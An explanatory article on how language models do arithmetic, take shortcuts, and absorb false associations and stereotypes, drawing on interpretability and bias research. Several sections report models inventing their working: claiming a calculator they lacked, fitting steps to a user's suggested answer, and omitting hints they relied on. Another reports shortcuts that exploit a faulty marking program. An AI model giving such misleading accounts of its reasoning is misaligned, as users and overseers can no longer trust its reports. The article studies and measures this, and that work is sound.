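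Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to even numbers, a particular remainder after division, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. The researchers listed such rules and compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fitted each rule. They counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match. By that measure, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

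### How weak rules add up

No single rule gives the answer, but each can raise the scores of the numbers that fit it. The model then turns these scores into probabilities. The next table illustrates this for 226 − 68, with three invented rules that each add 2 to the score of any number that fits. The probabilities assume that the four numbers in the table are the only candidates.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
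|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result is between 140 and 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total score | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Probability | 9.6% | 9.6% | 71.1% | 9.6% |

Each rule fits several wrong answers, but only 158 fits all three. Without the last rule, the model would be less certain but would still mostly narrow the answer to 156 and 158, at 44% each.

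The real model behaved similarly. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They then chose the neurons for each sum separately. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to the sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules did not. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These tests are the best evidence for the account, because the researchers could predict from the numbers in a sum which neurons the model would need to solve it.

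The account explains the model's mistakes less well. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. These neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model was wrong, which suggests that the rules were too weak or did not always activate when they should have.

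Models also seem to use the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written in a different form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The three forms shared a core of important neurons, and the overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important in each layer. They then took problems that a model had solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

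So a model that fails a word problem may still have the neurons for the sum, and the fault may be in the input they receive. But the copied activations came from a correct solution of the same sum and may have supplied the answer, so the experiment doesn't show why the wording caused the failure.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, or patterns with a recognisable meaning, and mapped how the features affected one another.

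Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining features for "near 36" and "near 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The two results together gave 95.

An estimate and the last digit are enough to get the exact answer, provided the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and 95 is the nearest to 92. This method doesn't require carrying a digit from one column to the next.

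When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. The explanation described a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but not the one the model had used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its method of adding directly, without requiring that the model be able to describe it.

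The model had not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59, because the feature for a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which it could get by adding 36 to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

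### Whether many rules make an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm. Other researchers disagree, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into two camps. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm. On a clock with ten hours, moving nine hours on from 6 leads to 5, which is the last digit of 6 + 9. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the different digits of an answer, and describes this as a structured process that goes beyond heuristics.

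These findings may describe the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be one part of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use repeating patterns of this kind, but regard them as only some of the rules involved.

A method can rely on memorised rules and still be an algorithm. Column addition relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it counts as an algorithm because its steps work for numbers of any length. The two-path method has no such guarantee, because its estimate has to be within 5 of the answer however large the numbers are. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum near 95, but only about 0.005% for a sum near 95,000.

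A model that writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right has to know whether a column will receive a carried digit before it has worked out the columns to the right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models use a rule that looks only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for longer lists of numbers.

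When two numbers are added, the carry from the next column to the right is uncertain only if that column's digits add up to 9, which happens for one pair of digits in ten. With four numbers, the columns further right can carry over up to 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever the column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in three cases in ten.

Most of these rules use facts that are relevant to the answer, unlike shortcuts based on word frequency. The last digits of 36 and 59, for example, determine the last digit of their sum. GPT-4's counting was affected by how common the number 30 is, which has nothing to do with how many letters are in a list. A model that gets 226 − 68 wrong may have used only relevant facts about the numbers, but used them too weakly.

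The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed patterns that people do not readily recognise. Nikankin and colleagues point out that column addition depends on separating numbers into digits, so models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The traced models all had to answer at once, and a model that writes out its working could use another method.

### When written steps hide the cue

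Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A reasoning model writes its steps before the answer, and they become part of its input, so it could carry the 1 as its steps describe. But it might also write steps that don't affect the answer, or fit them to an answer it already has.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of its arithmetic were sometimes honest and sometimes misleading. In one problem, a trace of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked out the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.

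In a third problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model needed to calculate the same cosine and multiply it by 5. Instead, it worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find, so the examples show that a model can invent its working but not how often it does.

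Researchers measure how often a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

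Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

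Models often acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not reveal their models' raw reasoning, so their users are usually in that position.

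These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. A model may mention a professor's opinion without admitting that it relied on that opinion. In the first study, models acknowledged hints based on someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint. In the second, they mentioned these hints more openly than any other type. Young also found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Reasoning models often leave out a cue they have used, but a single figure for how often would be misleading.

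Written steps can also be unnecessary without concealing a shortcut. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on models' answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely reduced accuracy. Similarly, a person may write out a sum in full when they already know the answer. To show that a model took a shortcut, researchers need evidence of what it used instead of the steps.

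### Learning to skip a step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models from scratch to see when they would stop using their own steps. Each training example consisted of a problem, one step and an answer, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers put random errors into some problems and some steps. To test a trained model, they replaced the 18 in its step with a random number. The model's answer would change if it used the step and stay the same if it worked directly from the problem.

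When the training data contained few errors, the models used the step, which left them one operation to do instead of two. When 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained an error, a model at first relied on the step and got about 90% of the answers right. With further training, it began to work directly from the problem, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. It still wrote the step, but the step no longer affected the answer. Ordinary training produced this change because the problem now predicted the answer better than the step did.

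In another experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the problems to the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, with numbers that wrapped around at 38. The value of c now gave a cue, because the answer was more likely to be 0 when c was 0, 2 or 19. The researchers report that models relied less on the written step when this cue was present, and conclude that shortcuts encourage models to skip their reasoning.

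At least part of the reported difference must come from the arithmetic of the task. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains. If c is 19, half of all replacements for the step leave the correct answer the same, and if c is 2, one in 19 does. A model that always used its step would therefore keep its answer about 52% of the time on problems with the cue, but about 8% of the time on all problems. The experiment with errors does not have this flaw, because any change to the first number in 18 − 19 changes the answer.

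### Catching an early decision

If a model takes its answer from a hint, it should be sure of the answer before it has done much reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this to build a detector called ConfLens. After each step of the reasoning, they insert a marker that makes the model answer at once, and look at the probabilities it gives to the next token. They calculate its confidence as

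C = Σ p × ln p

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each, C is −1.39. If it gives one answer 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, C is −0.17. A model that is already close to 0 after the first few steps has probably settled on its answer.

The researchers created three kinds of shortcut in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The first was a statement that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, which was correct. For the second, they trained a model on questions that revealed the answer indirectly, for example by using it as the question's number. The third, strictly a loophole, was a fault in the marking. In mathematics, the marking program used during training also accepted any number divisible by 5. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty marking and failed without it.

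The table gives F1 scores for detecting shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 is perfect. In the first method, GPT-4o checks the reasoning for signs of a shortcut. TRACE, an earlier method, samples eight answers at a time to measure how much reasoning the model needed.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reads the reasoning | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's opinion | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
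| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty marking | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's opinion | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty marking | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens performed about as well as TRACE on mathematics and better on code, and it took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Both usually did much better than GPT-4o, so the timing of a decision revealed shortcuts that the written reasoning did not. But no method was very useful for detecting the professor's influence on code.

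Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether its answer would pass. In five of the six settings, it expressed less confidence in its shortcut answers than in its honest ones, although its early commitment had shown the opposite. As with Claude's account of its sum, the model's own report was a poor guide to how it had reached the answer.

But early confidence does not always indicate a shortcut. A model that can recall that 7 × 8 is 56 should have high confidence in that answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in mathematics by keeping only challenging questions, and they set the detector's threshold using examples they had already classified. The detector would probably raise more false alarms on a mix of easy and hard questions where the shortcuts were unknown.

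### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Researchers can also test for shortcuts by changing parts of a problem that should not affect the method. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the numbers in school word problems and added irrelevant clauses. Naganna and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' performance varies noticeably between versions of the same problem.

A problem might ask how many apples are left if Mia has 12 and eats 3, and a new version might add that two of the apples are green. A model that also subtracts the 2 has used that number only because it appears in the problem. It would have learned this shortcut from ordinary school problems, in which nearly every number is needed. A drop in accuracy after the numbers change is harder to interpret, because the new sums may be more difficult. The model Nikankin and colleagues studied got some sums right and others wrong even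 without a story around them. An irrelevant clause might also mislead people, since pupils expect a teacher to have included it for a reason.

Changing the numbers in a problem now affects accuracy less, at least for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost very little accuracy when the numbers changed, although that test added no irrelevant clauses. Models that reason still rely on some cues, as o1's results on ciphers showed. The results for letter case were inconclusive.

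A similar dispute concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The Quanta article reports no new test.

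### Proofs that nobody had written

If a model solves an open mathematical problem, that is good evidence that it can do more than follow shortcuts, because the problem had no known answer that the model could have predicted from a cue.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they form a square with sides of one unit, and five if they form two equilateral triangles of the same side length that share a side. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the maximum number of such pairs can grow as points are added, so repeating his conjecture would have given the wrong answer. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in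 *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

Quanta Magazine mentions other successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, work with the proof checker Lean, which rejects proofs that only look convincing. Bubeck said OpenAI's model did not use Lean for the unit distance problem.

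A proof is also much harder to get right by accident than a multiple-choice answer. A model can choose the correct option because it is in capitals or because a professor recommended it, but a single wrong step can make a proof fail. A correct proof therefore has to depend on the problem at many points, even if familiar patterns helped the model find each step.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati welcomes these results but doubts that the models reason as their written steps suggest. He told Quanta Magazine that they probably perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the written steps help them recall useful text. A correct proof cannot refute this claim, because the claim is about how the model finds the proof. The published reasoning for the unit distance problem cannot settle the question either, because OpenAI released a rewritten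 summary instead of the raw text.

The proofs show that language models can do more than follow shortcuts. They are much weaker evidence of which method a model will use on an everyday question, where a familiar cue usually leads quickly to the right answer and nobody checks the steps. In the month of the unit distance proof, GPT-5.5 still got Horrocks's car wash question wrong with its thinking mode off.

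## Words that appear together: false facts and stereotypes

Two words co-occur when they appear close together or in the same document. How often they co-occur is a useful guide to facts. For example, many texts mention Canada and Ottawa together because Ottawa is the capital. But texts about Canada also mention Toronto, perhaps more often. A model that answers with the word that appeared most often alongside "Canada" in its training data will get some facts right and others wrong. When the words that often appear together are a group of people and an occupation or trait, the same tendency produces a stereotype.

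### Facts and frequent pairs

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They took facts from LAMA, a test that covers 41 relations, and had the models complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". All four models had trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, which let the researchers count how many training documents contained both the subject and the answer of each fact.

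They also wrote a simple program that used only these counts. For each question, it picked the answer that shared the most documents with the subject, choosing from the correct answers to all questions of the same type. It was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J, the largest of the four models. A good score on this test therefore can't show whether a model has learned the facts or only which words appear together.

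In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, GPT-J answered that La Promesse was created in France, but the right answer is Belgium. The title appeared with "France" in 3,420 documents and with "Belgium" in 87. GPT-J also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

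The next table groups GPT-J's mistakes by how often the right answer appeared in documents that mentioned the subject. It leaves out facts where the right answer appeared in all of those documents, since no wrong answer could appear in more.

| Subject's documents with the right answer | Subject's documents with the model's wrong answer | Mistakes where the wrong answer was the more frequent pair |
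|---|---|---|
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

The rise to 95% is partly arithmetic. When the right answer appears in only 1% of the subject's documents, most other plausible answers appear in more, so even a random mistake would usually be a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. The middle column is better evidence that GPT-J was choosing words that often accompanied the subject. For the rarest facts, its wrong answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average.

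Some of these words, such as "France" and "London", may appear alongside almost any other word because they are common in all sorts of documents. A model that simply preferred common words would make many of the same mistakes. Pointwise mutual information, the measure used to find the clue words in inference tests, corrects for how common each word is. Kang and Choi used it in another simple program for guessing facts, but not to sort the model's mistakes.

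Larger models recalled more facts, but they still did worse on facts whose words rarely appeared together. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the researchers had to use the Pile as a substitute for those models' undisclosed training data. Rare facts are also harder for a model that uses no shortcut, because something like a little-known person's birthplace can't be deduced, and the model has little to go on if the fact seldom appeared in its training data.

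Kang and Choi then trained the four models further on 70% of the facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose substantially, and all but the smallest model memorised most of the facts they had trained on. The facts they did not memorise tended to be rare in the Pile, even though they were stated outright in the further training data. When the researchers removed the half of the training facts with the most frequent pairs, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in the training set but fewer of the common ones. The removal made almost no difference on facts outside the training set.

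*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, NeurIPS 2024) offers an explanation for why new facts are hard to teach to language models. A model trained on a few texts that state a fact tends to learn that the words appear together, not how they are related. It may then repeat the fact in a familiar sentence but be unable to reason with it.

### Two-step questions

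Some questions depend on a fact that they do not mention. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" To work out the answer, a model needs to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is American, and her name often appears with "United States", so a model could give the right answer without using the year. For an American born in 1980, when the Soviet Union hosted the Games, the same association would give the wrong answer.

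Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove this possibility. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. They then removed the subject from each question, as in "In the year the person was born", and discarded the question for any model that still answered it correctly. They scored each model only on questions where it got both separate facts right, and did not let it write down the middle step.

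On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the models' average score was about three times as high. In an older test, Compositional Celebrities, the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appeared together in at least one document of a public training collection. Earlier scores therefore probably overstated the models' ability.

The low scores don't mean that models always skip the middle step. GPT-4o got 7.6% of the filtered questions right, but its score depended heavily on the type of missing fact. It scored 84.5% when the missing fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the 7,232 questions involve a year, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8%.

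Yang and colleagues also looked for the unstated intermediate answer inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B. They found it more often on questions about countries, which models usually answered correctly. For another model, OLMo 7B, they had the whole training text in order. It correctly answered 13 two-step questions at some point in training, and for 12 of them it had learned the two separate facts first. The subject and answer had never appeared together in the text it had been trained on by then, so direct association cannot explain these answers.

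*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model can complete this prompt by first identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then using what it knows about him to name his mother. For some types of relation, the researchers found signs of both steps in over 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step.

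*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), concludes from the threefold drop that much of the models' apparent reasoning is "illusory". That is fair for questions about years, but the results for countries held up after the filtering. The survey also describes work by Ju and colleagues on editing facts directly in a model's parameters. Some edits should have changed the answer to a two-step question but did not, often because a group of neurons linked the subject straight to the old answer, a shortcut that does no harm until a fact changes.

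### Occupations and pronouns

In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", "she" could be either person, so the sentence doesn't settle who was late, and neither can an encyclopedia, as it could for a question of fact. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four chatbots 15 sentences of this kind and asked whom the pronoun referred to.

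Each sentence had four versions, with the two occupations in either order and with "he" or "she". Comparing these versions shows whether a model relies on a gender stereotype or chooses in some other way. A model that always picks the subject of the sentence, or always picks the nurse because nurses seem likelier to be late, will give the same answer for both pronouns. Only a model that links the pronoun to the occupation will switch from the nurse to the doctor when "she" becomes "he".

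All four models did this. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". The order of the occupations had no reliable effect. The models pointed out the sentence's ambiguity only 5% of the time.

As a check, the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse, because she was late". The models were then right 97% to 99% of the time, even when the names went against the stereotype, so the link between nurses and women did not prevent them from using clearer evidence. However, "Mary" also often appears with "she", so a model could solve these sentences by following the stronger of two associations.

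When Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the four models mostly agreed that it could. One of these had at first given a single answer over 99% of the time, but then explained the ambiguity correctly in over 80% of cases. The follow-up question hints at the right reply, so some of the models' replies may have been simple agreement. But the detailed explanations suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge of grammar and had not used it.

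Other explanations were false. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" has to stay until the grading is finished. One model took "he" to mean the professor, and its explanation was that "professor" was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", it chose the teaching assistant with the same explanation, although "professor" was still closer. Over 20% of the explanations appealed to grammar, but none of these could correctly rule out the other reading. Another 5% to 15% relied openly on gender, for instance by calling the nurse the only female person in the sentence. Claude's account of carrying the 1 described a valid way to add 36 and 59, but these rules do not lead to the answers they were supposed to justify.

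### The surgeon riddle

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people may miss if they assume surgeons are men.

In a conversation shared on the website of the French developer Mistral AI, a user changed the riddle so that it began with "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" refusing to operate. Mistral's chatbot still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and explained that the riddle challenges the assumption that surgeons are male.

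The wrong answer came from an association between the wording of a famous riddle and its solution, which was strong enough to override both the stereotype and the text. This bias differs from the one in the sentences about nurses, since a model that linked surgeons with men would have said "father", which is correct here. The model also repeated the solution's message about gender bias.

One conversation doesn't show how often this happens. In examples that users have published, newer models sometimes notice the change and sometimes miss it. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed it in one example, but its instructions had told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests this more systematically with 30 riddles, each paired with a version without the trick. For example, a cowboy who arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday must have a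 horse called Friday. If he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, and a model that still mentions the horse is answering the original riddle instead of the question it was given. The test also includes people, who may make the same mistake.

### Association tests

Developers train chatbots not to express prejudice, and this training works well on direct questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard tests. One of these describes people from different groups and asks a question that the description does not answer, such as which of them did not work hard enough. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell.

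They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study people. It measures how quickly someone sorts words when, say, women's names and words about family share a key, compared with when women's names and words about careers do. Chatbots don't press keys, so Bai and colleagues gave them a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. They scored the result as

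bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype completely, 0 if it shows no preference and −1 if it reverses the stereotype. In one test, GPT-4 split 14 school subjects evenly between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were in the humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A single list proves little, because a random split into two groups of seven would score at least this high about 14% of the time. The study used over 33,000 prompts and, across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

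The largest effects were for race. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Some of the effect of "black" may come from the colour, since English uses the word in many gloomy expressions that have nothing to do with race. Consistent with this, the models showed less bias when the test used African or Arab names, and none for Asian or Hispanic names.

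A more general objection is that the test forces a model to write Julia or Ben after "wedding", and following a stereotype is an obvious way to complete an otherwise pointless task. The result shows that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that it would act on it in other tasks.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. In one test, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it matched a Black and a White candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive. The models again favoured the stereotype on 19 of the 21 topics, though less strongly than in the word lists.

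GPT-4's decisions were less biased when each prompt was about one person than when it compared two. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. A comparison requires a different answer for each person, so a slight preference can decide the result every time.

The word lists also predicted the decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the bias score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it had already written "Julia" after the words about weddings when it chose who should lead the workshop. It may have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship between associations and discriminatory medical decisions in a newer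 set of ten models. Bias was strongest for race and socioeconomic status.

### Reasoning models and effort

Word-list tests record a model's answers rather than how long it takes to answer, which is what the original test measures in people. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, came closer to that measure by counting the tokens that reasoning models wrote before they answered.

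Each prompt gave the model a rule, such as always putting men with career and women with family, and then a name to sort. A second condition reversed the rule. The right answer follows from the rule in both cases, and the two rules are equally simple. In one example, a model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

The researchers ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 phrasings of each question. One test paired flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, and another did the same with musical instruments and weapons. The other eight were about people and covered race, gender, age and illness. The table shows the number of tests on which each model used reliably more or reliably fewer tokens when the rule went against the usual association.

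| Model | More tokens | Fewer tokens | No reliable difference | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0 | 2 | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 7 | 0 | 21.3% |

On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens when the rule went against the association. The effects were smaller for DeepSeek-R1.

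Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved like the other models on flowers, instruments and age, but on race, gender and illness it used more tokens when the rule *matched* the association. In its reasoning, it often discussed whether the task was biased. It named the Implicit Association Test in 16% of its answers, and did so more often when the rule went against the stereotype, which should have made those answers longer. Lee and Lai think that safety training probably caused the reversal, but could not explain it fully.

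The two models also refused in opposite cases, nearly always on race. About 84% of Claude's refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's came when the rule went against it, for example when it had to put African American names with pleasant words. Both models seem to have learned to avoid the subject, but o3-mini's pattern of refusals favoured the stereotype.

Extra tokens are evidence of an association but not of a wrong decision, and the study did not test whether the extra effort led to worse answers. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more when the answer to a cipher was improbable, and a careful reader might pause over a rule that seemed odd. The effect for flowers and insects suggests that going against any familiar pairing takes the five models tested, all from 2025, more effort.

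### Reflecting, exaggerating or using a base rate

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. A model might reproduce the associations in its training text, or exaggerate them. It might also be using a base rate, which is how common something is in a group. Base rates can be informative. Most nurses are women, for example, so "she" is some evidence that the pronoun refers to the nurse.

The link to the training text is well supported. Lee and Lai report that researchers in 2017 tested word embeddings, lists of numbers computed from the words that appear around each word, and found the same ten associations that Lee and Lai use in their own tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work to support the view that people's implicit biases also come from regularities in their surroundings and need not reflect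 personal hostility. But training text may not be the only source of bias in models. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new biases by trying options and adjusting to the results.

Kotek and colleagues compared their models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems, and with US statistics on who does each job. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, choices for "he" correlated at 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46. The models' choices therefore matched people's beliefs more closely than the job statistics for "he", but only slightly more closely for "she".

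Kotek and colleagues also found that, with "she", the models chose stereotypically female occupations more often, and stereotypically male ones less often, than either the ratings or the statistics would suggest. However, the share of women in an occupation is not quite the right standard, because a model's choice depends on both occupations in the sentence.

Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be late. The probability that "she" is the nurse is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, and the probability that "he" is the doctor is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. A model that computed these probabilities and always gave the more probable answer would choose the nurse for every "she" and the doctor for every "he". Its answers would exaggerate the gender difference between the two jobs even though its probabilities were correct.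 Researchers would need the probabilities behind a model's answers to find out whether those are exaggerated too.

The same thing can happen when models write about people. Researchers had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 short descriptions of imaginary patients, then compared the patients' race and gender with those of real patients. o3-mini misrepresented race for 78% of the 18 conditions studied and gender for 56%. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 89% and 67%. Both models made too many patients Black when describing illnesses that people associate with Black patients, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. For these illnesses, the median misrepresentation was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4.

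Some of these illnesses are more common among Black people, so the models started from a real difference in rates. They may have described a typical patient each time instead of varying the patients to represent the whole group. One such description is harmless, but a medical student who learned from a thousand of them would get the wrong idea of who has these illnesses. Generated text becomes uniform in style for related reasons.

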